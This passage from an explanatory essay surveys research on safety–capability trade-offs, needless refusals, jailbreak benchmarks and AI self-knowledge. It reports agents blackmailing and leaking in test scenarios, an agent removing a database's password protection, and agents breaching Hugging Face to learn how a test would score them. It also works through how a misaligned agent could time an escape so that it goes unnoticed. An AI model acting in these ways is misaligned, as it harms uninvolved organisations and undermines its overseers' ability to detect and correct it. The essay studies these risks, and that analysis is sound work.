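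Whether those 50 count as lost capability depends on who is judging. An employee who wanted a colleague's files will think the model has become less useful, while the company will probably think it has improved. Standard benchmarks rarely contain forbidden requests, so they can show no loss even when the model has become much less useful to some users.

Needless refusals are mistakes that better training could in principle remove, since a perfect judge of requests would never turn down a harmless one. But a model that has to judge from a few ambiguous words will make some errors, and training it to refuse less can let more harmful requests through. Sun and colleagues cut needless refusals by more than half, but safety fell by 3 points. Better information, such as who is asking and what they are allowed to do, would ease this trade-off.

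Plaut's agents also seem to have had room to improve. They became less helpful as they became safer, even though tasks such as the disk clean-up could be done both safely and helpfully.

### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, argues that researchers should look for safety methods that also make systems more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful. The raw model could continue a piece of text but was poor at following requests. AI companies adopted RLHF because their products needed it, whether or not they cared about safety. The post accepts that trade-offs will remain, but argues that a good technique can shift the whole trade-off curve, so that a developer gets more safety and more capability.

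In a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers with grant funding, about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than those colleagues turned out to be. These answers are about which research people should do, so someone could give them and still expect safety training to reduce a model's ability.

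Commenters on the post objected, among other things, that it compares RLHF with no further training. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model might become even more capable. Suppose a raw model scores 50, a model trained to be helpful and harmless scores 70, and one trained only to be helpful scores 74. Training for both qualities raises the raw model's score by 20 points, but the result is 4 points lower than with training for helpfulness alone. The authors replied that some techniques inherently improve both qualities, and that refusing harmful requests is a small part of what separates GPT-4 from its raw version.

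OpenAI's later experiment partly answers this objection, because its comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training and still scored lower on science and programming. But Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the model rewarded for general helpfulness only on alignment and health tests, so it is unclear whether that reward would have raised the science and programming scores just as much.

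Another commenter pointed out that alignment research can improve AI systems in general while safe ones remain harder to build than dangerous ones. Suppose it would take 10 years to build a very powerful dangerous system and 15 to build a safe one, and a new alignment technique shortens these times to 8 and 12 years. The technique's own tax is negative because it improves capability, but the dangerous system would still be ready four years before the safe one. The authors agreed that the two questions are separate. They want techniques useful enough that a company trying to build the most capable system would choose the safer design.

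A more basic objection was that RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which may hide problems instead of solving them. If so, a model can score higher for both safety and capability while its less visible faults remain. The authors replied that current models would be more dangerous without RLHF because they would more readily explain how to make weapons. Both points can be true, because testing whether a model refuses to give a stranger bomb-making instructions reveals little about what it would do when no one could tell that its actions were harmful.

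## Do more capable models turn out safer?

A company that wants a better clean-up agent will usually switch to a newer model instead of retraining its old one, and may hope the newer model is also safer. Some kinds of safety improve with capability, since an agent that understands file systems will delete fewer files by accident. But more capable models do worse on other safety measures, and capability makes almost no difference on several.

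### Which safety scores rise with ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the apparent progress on safety was really progress in capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths into one capability score for each model. To weight the tests, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

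They then ranked the models by capability and on each of a range of safety benchmarks, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of +1 means that the safety ranking matches the capability ranking exactly, −1 means that it is reversed, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

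| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.53 |
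| Not repeating the user's own opinion back (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for advertising better scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, which a developer could do just by training a larger model.

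Safety improvements that correlate highly with capability can still be real. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous to combine is better off with a model that knows the answer, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they argue that this kind of safety would have improved anyway, so working on it is a poor use of safety researchers' time, and the improvement is a poor reason to call a developer responsible.

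The benchmarks with high positive correlations mostly test a model's knowledge, while several of those with negative correlations test how it tends to behave. A model can correctly identify flattery as dishonest and still flatter. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only as a rough guide, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with ability. The weapons result has a different explanation. A model with more knowledge of chemistry also has more knowledge of poisons, but the benchmark does not measure whether it would share that knowledge.

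For calibration, the answer depended on the formula. When Ren and colleagues scored models by the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. When they used the Brier score, it was 0.96. For a model that states the same confidence every time, the Brier score (where lower is better) is:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

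Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 95% of the time and always states 100%. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. B is overconfident but gets a much better score, 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The Brier score is useful for training a single model, as in RLCR, but misleading for comparing models of different ability. The calibration errors that Damani and colleagues reported for RLCR do not have this problem. On this evidence, a developer can't rely on greater ability to make a model's confidence more accurate.

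### Comparisons of newer models and agents

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and most of its tests involve answering questions rather than acting. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons on models released in 2024 and 2025, and included tests of how the models behave as agents. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and later added more models to two of the three comparisons.

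| Behaviour | Correlation with ability, original group | Correlation with ability, expanded group |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing forbidden requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More knowledgeable models were better at the job, but knowledge had no consistent relation with safety. Both safety correlations rose when the group grew, though Wang and colleagues could not rule out that either change was due to chance.

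Their study also shows how easily a comparison of a few models can mislead. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' work appeared to trade off against avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

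A model's safety seemed to depend more on which company made it than on its ability. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Among models from the same company, the correlation between ability and safety averaged close to zero. After adjusting for ability, Wang and colleagues still found large differences in safety between companies, although each company contributed only a few models.

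In other recent comparisons, capability was also a weak guide to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to do dangerous things when given the tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular user ranking of chat models. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models and also the widest gap between capability and avoiding harm. None of these studies found that making models less capable would make them safe.

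### Weak models can look safe

A test that counts only harm can give an incapable agent the same score as a good one. Suppose someone asks an agent to download a song on their phone, and the next screen requires a paid subscription. A good agent stops and asks the user, while a reckless one taps the button and pays. A third agent can't work out the screen and scrolls aimlessly, so it spends no money either.

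*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 700 such moments from real phone use and recorded whether each agent took a safe action, an unsafe action or neither. The main results cover 684 of the moments.

| Agent | General phone-use score | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% |
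| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM did no harm in 90.5% of cases, slightly better than Gemini's 89.6%, but it took the safe action in only 19.0%. When it acted on the decision a screen presented, it chose safely two-thirds of the time. If it learned to act on these decisions as often as Gemini and still chose safely at the same rate, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 24%.

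The weakest agent rarely caused harm, the middle four often did, and the top three did so fairly rarely. An agent may become more dangerous as it learns to use a phone, then safer again if its judgment improves to match. Eight models are too few to establish this pattern. Ability alone would not explain it either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general score, yet MobileAgent took unsafe actions more than four times as often.

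Tang and colleagues rightly stress that stronger agents are not reliably safer, but the three strongest agents in their table were also the three that most often took the safe action. The results fit the view that some ability is necessary for safe behaviour but not sufficient.

Weak models can also look safe in other kinds of test. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) gave models harmful requests spread over several images, and found that some models seemed safe because they had not understood the request. When it compared two ordinary models with their reasoning versions, the version that understood better also gave more harmful answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a related problem in simulated tasks, where an agent's harmful action sometimes fails because a tool breaks or an account has too little money. The agent did nothing to prevent the harm, and the same attempt might have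 succeeded in a real system.

In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Even a program with no ability, answering "unsafe" every time, would have beaten five of the 21 models on the test's main score.

*SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives no credit for needless refusals, where the agent had a clear safe way to do the job. It puts 12.5% of runs in a separate "incapable" category because the agent avoided harm only by giving up or refusing without good reason. The harmful rate across 13 models was 73.8%. Counting needless refusals as safe would have lowered it only to 71.8% and left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, so the agents' main problem in this test was harmful action.

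A safety evaluation can also err in the opposite direction, by counting incoherent answers as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model learned to answer in single letters, even when asked for help with something harmful. An automated judge flagged 48.7% of its answers to such questions as harmful, up from 27.0% before training, although a single letter could hardly help anyone do harm.

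Capable agents fail in ways that are harder to notice. *AgentAbstain* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fails through "over-capability", while weaker models fail because they can't do the work. In one *SABER* task, Claude Opus 4.6 removed the password protection from a database in a project that appeared to be in live use. Li and Zhao argue that failures are most dangerous when the agent completes the task but exceeds its authority. A company may not notice such a failure for months, but it will notice at once if an agent can't find the right button.

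A model's good record in conversation is weak evidence that it will act safely when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused unsafe requests in chat but carried them out when they had tools. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A company choosing an agent needs to test the model with the tools it will use.

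### What 32 models did under attack

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, by Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), is the largest of these comparisons. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful requests. They used 56 jailbreaks and four stronger attacks, and ranked each model by its results under the attack that worked best against it.

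They found no consistent relation between a model's size and its safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families tended to be more vulnerable. Size is an imperfect measure of ability, since a small new model may outperform a large old one. Hägele and colleagues likewise found no simple link between a model's size and how consistent its mistakes are.

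The three safest models were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning helped most against the strongest attacks. On one set of requests, GPT-OSS-120B produced no harmful responses with full reasoning, but 35.2% of its responses were harmful with shorter reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to reflection, which gives a model a chance to detect that it has started to go wrong.

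In another test, which used ordinary harmful requests, full reasoning raised the rate of harmful responses from 9.3% to 16.3% across four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was, and most of the increase came from the reasoning text. The rate with full reasoning was 10.8% for final answers alone.

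A model's safety also depended on how it acquired its reasoning ability. DeepSeek passed on its R1 model's reasoning to other companies' models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. After distillation, one attack on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 58.6% of the time, up from 7.9%. This resembles the loss of refusals that Huang and colleagues found in other reasoning models.

Newer models were often safer than their predecessors. The attack success rate for a Mistral model from December 2025 was 40.2% lower than for one from September 2023, and recent Qwen models also improved on earlier ones. But Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air, both from mid-2025, were less safe than the smaller and older Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suspect the differences between families reflect how much each developer invested in safety. Wang and colleagues' finding of differences between companies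 fits this explanation.

Leading commercial models varied just as widely. One attack worked on 0.2% of requests to GPT-5.2, 3.5% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% of those to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures reflect differences between services as well as models, because the attack works best through features that only some companies offer. A developer could reduce this risk by changing the service, without making the model less capable.

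The study measures only resistance to harmful requests, so it provides no evidence on whether a clean-up agent will delete the wrong folder. The judge was a Qwen model, and so were some of the models it judged.

### The developers' own assessments

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, and they publish some of the results when they release a model. OpenAI measured behaviour and found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions. Anthropic also publishes an overall judgment of alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model will itself act against people's intentions. It has not judged this risk to be lower as its models have become more capable.

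Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as the most capable in the Sonnet line and rates its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a similar rating of "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", according to that model's card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

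Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low risk. The reassurance therefore comes partly from the model's behavior and partly from its limited capabilities. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 still got the same overall rating as Opus 4.8.

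A more capable model can behave no worse in tests than a weaker one and still pose more risk, because it could do more damage in the rare cases where it misbehaves. Tests may also be less informative for more capable models if these models can detect when they are being tested or hide what they are doing.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the risk is rising because alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. The second point is easy to check. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 95% if it is 5%, so one such year does almost nothing to show which figure is right. The first point is harder to assess because nobody has a common scale for comparing progress in alignment with progress in capabilities.

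Incidents have also made Anthropic less sure of its assessments. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It also reports that these two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic has released.

Two incidents of this kind became public in the summer of 2026. In July, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, published its findings on a test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them.

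These agents were doing security tests, which call for attacks on computer systems, so we can't infer from the incidents how often an agent would do such things in ordinary office work. But they show that agents can go beyond the limits of a test and harm organisations that had no part in it. A weaker agent might have tried the same thing and failed, and the test might then have recorded it as harmless.

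### Fewer failures and more harm

Most of the studies above measure how often a model fails. An agent that fails less often can still do more harm in total if companies give it more work, as in the earlier example of the agent with 200,000 jobs a year. With the severity of each failure included, the total is:

total expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average severity of a failure

Suppose companies give their agents a million tasks a year, 1% of the tasks go wrong, and each failure costs someone $100. Failures then cost $1 million a year. A better model cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, but companies give it ten times as many tasks and wider permissions, and the average failure becomes three times as costly. Failures now cost 10 million × 0.002 × $300 = $6 million a year, six times as much as before.

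The average harm per task has fallen from $1.00 to $0.60, but total harm has grown. To keep the total at $1 million, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.033%, one-thirtieth of its original level. The benefits of the extra work could still outweigh the extra harm, but they may go to people other than those harmed. The supplier with files on the company's drive would bear some of the harm and get none of the benefit.

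The figures in this example are invented, and the evidence for the three factors is uneven. Researchers have measured failure rates, but mostly in simulations, and the results differ greatly from one test to another. AI companies can count how many tasks their systems handle, but the studies above do not connect such counts to failures. Severity is the least certain of the three. The strong correlation between ability and weapons knowledge, and the growing cyber capabilities that Anthropic reports, suggest that the worst possible failure is getting worse, but they don't show how severe the average failure is. The PocketOS deletion and the breaches of 2026 are individual cases, and people are more likely to hear about serious incidents than minor ones.

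The factors also affect one another. Suppose the better model fails at 0.2% of the old, easy jobs and at 2% of harder jobs that nobody would have given to the old model. If the harder jobs make up half of its work, its overall failure rate is 1.1%, slightly above the old model's 1%, even though it is better at everything. With ten times as many tasks and each failure three times as harmful, total harm would be 33 times as high as before.

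## Does better self-knowledge make an AI system safer or more dangerous?

An agent that takes on harder jobs will do less damage if it can tell which of them are beyond it. This takes self-knowledge, meaning an accurate idea of what it knows, what it can do and where it tends to go wrong. But a system with harmful goals could use the same knowledge to decide when to act on them.

### The case for wise machines

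*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems lack wisdom, mainly because their metacognition is poor. It describes wisdom as a way of handling problems that calculation can't settle, perhaps because values conflict, the situation is too unfamiliar, or the best answer would take too much computation. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. They use metacognition to manage these strategies by looking for missing facts, choosing between strategies that conflict, and rejecting results that make no sense.

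In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both sensible rules, and she has to recognise which one applies.

Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to help AI systems in four ways. A system would be more robust because it would lower its confidence when facing something unfamiliar and notice when its methods gave inconsistent results. It could explain its decisions because it would keep track of how it made them. It would cooperate better because it would check what its partners know instead of assuming. It would be safer because it could anticipate its own failures and recognise risky situations.

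The paper reports no experiments, and the support for these steps is uneven. The safety claim is the best supported, since training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate with little loss of ability, at least on short questions. The claim about explanations has weaker support. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people may not observe their own reasons and may instead infer a plausible story afterwards. An AI system's explanations, such as the PocketOS agent's account of why it deleted the database, could have the same fault.

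The least certain step is from good metacognition to good goals. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI systems might too. But this is a correlation in people, who also grow up among others and need to get along with them. Even a person can have good metacognition and bad goals, as a careful embezzler does. The paper lists as an open question whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends.

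Johnson and colleagues answer such doubts by comparing wise AI with the status quo, in which companies rapidly make systems more capable without making them wiser. They concede that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt all AI progress.

### Do language models monitor themselves?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on current models. Researchers disagree about what counts as metacognition, and many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model checks and revises its output.

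A capable model can appear to know itself well just because it is good at the task. Psychologists try to separate the two with a measure called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well a system does a task, and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose model A has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9, while model B has a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 1.5. B's confidence is the better guide to which of its answers to trust. But B's M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is only 0.5, while A's is 0.9, so B makes poorer use of what it knows when it judges its own answers.

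The experimental findings conflict. Liu and colleagues cite some studies in which models behave in ways that resemble reflection, and others in which researchers conclude that models are far from judging their own confidence effectively. Prompting a model to reflect can improve its reasoning and make its stated uncertainty more faithful. But reasoning models can also reinforce a mistake while reflecting on it, then state the false answer with high confidence.

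It is also unclear whether models monitor themselves or only imitate people who do. Suppose the clean-up agent expresses doubt about a folder called "old_backup". It may have detected that its guess rests on weak evidence, or it may have learned that people often express doubt about folders with such names. Either way, it would be equally cautious about this folder. But if it were only imitating people, it would express no doubt about a folder called "temp" that held the only copy of the accounts, because the name would not prompt any. Imitation may therefore be good enough for familiar work but unreliable in the unfamiliar situations where self-knowledge matters most.

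### Self-knowledge in a misaligned system

A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. It could use self-knowledge to avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

Suppose the clean-up agent wants to copy itself to an outside server and will try once it thinks it has at least a 50% chance of success. Its real chance today is 5%. If it overconfidently estimates 60%, it tries immediately, and 95% of the time the company stops it and learns that something is badly wrong. If it knows its real chance, it waits. If the company later gives it wider permissions that raise its chance to 90%, it tries and usually succeeds.

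In this example, accurate self-knowledge raises the risk of a successful escape from 5% to 90%, and the company gets no warning. But the delay also gives the company's researchers time to discover the agent's real goal. If they have a 60% chance of doing so before the agent tries to escape, the risk falls to 36%. If the company's security stays good enough that the agent's chance of escaping never reaches 50%, the accurate agent never tries, while the overconfident one still tries and succeeds 5% of the time.

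Training a model to report its confidence honestly doesn't remove this problem, because the model could use the same skill to judge whether an escape would succeed, and then lie to people about its confidence.

### Overconfident AI researchers

A system can also cause a disaster without any hidden goal. AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help build new ones, and an overconfident system might wrongly conclude that its successor is safe. Suppose such a system approves a new model only when it is 99% sure the model is safe, but is right in only 90% of those cases. Over ten generations of models, the chance that every approved model is safe is about 35%. It would be about 90% if the system's confidence were accurate.

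One reply is that a system capable enough to be dangerous would soon notice its overconfidence and correct it, so overconfidence is a minor capability problem that safety researchers can ignore. Those who worry about overconfidence answer that the most successful people are often not the best calibrated, and that the first dangerous systems may likewise be brilliant at research but poor at judging it. Such a system might notice its overconfidence but be unable to correct it without losing other abilities.

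The reply seems strongest for work with quick feedback. An AI researcher can predict the results of many small experiments and learn from its errors, but it may find out only once, and too late, whether a powerful successor was safe. Practice at forecasting may not help much either, since a system could be good at predicting elections and still overrate its own work.

Other critics say that people often call a judgment overconfident when it is merely wrong. If a safety test measures the wrong thing, lowering every confidence estimate by ten points will make the AI researcher more hesitant but will not reveal the flaw in the test. A third reply is that overconfidence also makes systems less capable, because they start plans that fail. This would make an early misaligned system less dangerous, but it could also cause an honest attempt to build a safe successor to fail. The debate rests on arguments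 and analogies with people, and there is little direct experimental evidence to settle it.

### When an agent is about to run out

An agent that knows its resources are low may act against its user's interests even if its stated goal is the right one. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that has a budget of money, energy or a user's patience. Each reward or loss changes the budget, and the agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero:

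new budget = old budget + max(−old budget, reward)

The formula caps the agent's losses. An agent with 10 units left can lose only 10, even if its mistake makes someone else lose 100. Economists call this limited liability, and it is why the owners of a failing company may gamble with money they owe to others.

In one example, an assistant has one answer left and its user has 10 units of patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one.

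| Choice | Possible results | Average value to the user | Average value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 every time | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the extremely detailed answer because it counts the possible loss of 100 as a loss of only 10. The user would do better with the moderate answer.

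When many rounds remain, the same low budget makes the agent cautious instead. Running out of budget now would end all its future rewards, so it asks for more detail, even though a moderate answer would be worth more to the user. With a large enough budget, the agent has no reason for either distortion and gives the moderate answer. An agent that could not work out these consequences would have no reason to change its behaviour when its budget is low.

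Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safer action whose results don't overlap with those of the dangerous one. A bigger penalty for the worst result would have no effect here because the agent's loss is already capped. In the last round of the example, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral result would make the agent ask for more detail. The bonus could apply only when the budget is low, so that the agent doesn't pester a satisfied user. This remedy may not exist if every available action can lead to some of the same results.

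A second remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose. This takes more computation, so an agent may be reckless because it has too little computation to plan far enough ahead. A developer who can measure the damage after the agent stops could also penalize the agent for all of it, which would remove the cap that the model assumes.

Most of these results are proofs and calculations, but the researchers also tested five language models on a simple game. A player starts with $1 and in each round picks a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game stops if the player runs out of money. Over three rounds, a player who starts with gold and otherwise plays perfectly ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver, if someone else covers any debt. Over ten rounds, starting with silver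 is better.

Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold in the short game when the prompt let them think for as long as they needed, but silver when it told them to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't have extended reasoning, also chose silver in the short game. All five models chose silver in the ten-round game.

The models' extra thinking made things worse for whoever has to pay the debts. Choosing silver three times leaves that person with $4, while the strategy that is best for the agent leaves them with $1.25 on average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the test was not meant to give statistically significant results. The models' reasoning was also not always sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right coin in the ten-round game, but it mistakenly counted the full $10 loss that it had capped in the three-round game. The theory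 also assumes a single resource and an agent that reasons perfectly.

### Reasons to seek more computation and information

An agent that knows it has little computation or information also has a reason to get more. If it knows that it reasons better with more time, or that a missing document would settle a question, it can recognise that more computation or access would help it do almost any job better. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that training is likely to reinforce the tendency to seek resources, because many training tasks require an agent to acquire them.

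Suppose the clean-up agent has finished a job and thinks there is a 1% chance that it deleted something worth 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units. Each further check would halve the remaining expected loss by finding missing files in time to restore them, so the first check is worth 5 units, the next 2.5, then 1.25 and 0.625. If a check costs 1 unit, the agent should stop after three. But if its objective leaves out the cost of the company's computers, every further check is worthwhile and the agent never stops. The same kind of omission led an earlier agent to skip a check that would have protected a supplier.

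A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter describes an extreme version, in which an AI system completes its task and then uses up the world's resources to become more certain that it measured the result correctly. The reader thinks that giving resources diminishing value would prevent this. That seems doubtful, because another check still raises the chance of success, and the agent stops only if it also takes into account the resources the check uses.

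Agents can also do harm on a smaller scale when they seek information about their own task. OpenAI's agents did so if METR is right that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test would score them. Developers can still get much of the benefit of self-knowledge by letting an agent request more time or access, as long as someone else decides whether to grant it.

### Would risk-averse systems be safer?

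Writing for Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill accept that AI systems will probably want resources and propose training them to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to be misaligned, its developer could pay it a small amount to cooperate.

A misaligned system that values every dollar equally is much harder to satisfy. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the universe, its developer would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought recommends training systems to approximate this utility function instead, where w is the system's wealth in dollars:

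u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the system becomes, so the offer needed to prevent a rebellion depends mainly on the system's estimate of its chances of success. Forethought gives the $394 example in the table, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| System's estimate that a rebellion would succeed | System's estimate that the developer would pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
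|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | $11 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 60% | 51% | No offer is enough |
| 99% | 95% | No offer is enough |

Spread out over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day, and Forethought suggests paying much more to allow for errors.

These deals work better with systems that know their limits. A system with a 5% chance of success would accept $11 if it judged that chance correctly, but would refuse any sum if it thought the chance was 60%. Self-knowledge lets a misaligned system wait for a better moment, but it can also lead the system to accept a modest payment now. The deals fail when a system is so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed and knows it. Forethought therefore intends them for earlier systems, which could reveal their own misalignment or help with safety research before more powerful ones arrive.

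Forethought argues that risk-averse systems could be about as useful as systems that are not risk-averse. Hedge funds, for example, employ traders who are cautious with their own money and structure their bonuses so that they take more risk with the fund's. But risk aversion may reduce capability somewhat, because a system that strongly dislikes bad outcomes may refuse an instruction that would probably do great good if it also slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe. It is also difficult to reward research whose quality nobody can yet judge, and Forethought suggests audits or delayed payment. In its example, $633 paid after five years is equivalent to $394 paid today.

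Too much risk aversion would also be unsafe. A system with the recommended function would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than take a 99% chance of stealing $10. A much more risk-averse system would try to steal the $10, because even a tiny sum would satisfy it almost completely.

Another possible drawback is the loss of early warnings. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether such systems would wait to rebel until nobody could stop them. Forethought replied that a system that reveals its misalignment in return for payment would give a warning similar to that of a failed rebellion, without the damage. The payment would have to be real, with few conditions on how the system spends it, so that its spending shows its preferences. Even so, a failed escape would probably alarm governments more than an odd $1,000 purchase by an AI system.

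### Could a system reason its way out?

A clever system might decide that its risk aversion is foolish, since it makes the system prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought replies that these preferences, though strange, are consistent. A system that has them still maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off.

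The preferences also survive a common argument against risk aversion. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win $150 or lose $100. A cautious person might refuse to play once but agree to play 100 times, because the chance of an overall loss is then only about 2%. For the function above, a gamble is acceptable only if it lowers the average value of e^(−0.01w). This gamble multiplies that average by:

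0.5 × e^1 + 0.5 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 1.47

Playing 100 times multiplies it by 1.47¹⁰⁰, which is far worse. The system therefore refuses the whole series as well as the single gamble, and has no reason to change its attitude when it learns it will face many such choices.

This removes one reason for a system to abandon its risk aversion, but doesn't show that training would produce these preferences. A misaligned system might only pretend to be risk-averse during training. Developers can test its choices when thousands of dollars are at stake, but can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world.

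Forethought reports that in initial tests on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high stakes. The tests didn't give the models a real opportunity to rebel, so risk aversion is better suited to being one safeguard among several than the main one.

### Partners that lack some skills

Risk aversion is meant to make a capable system less willing to do harm. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, considers the advantages of a system that can't do the harm. People may prefer to babysit a child who doesn't know how to pick locks or set fires. For the same reason, a company might choose a human accountant over a more capable AI system if it were sure that the AI system could hack its accounts and the human couldn't.

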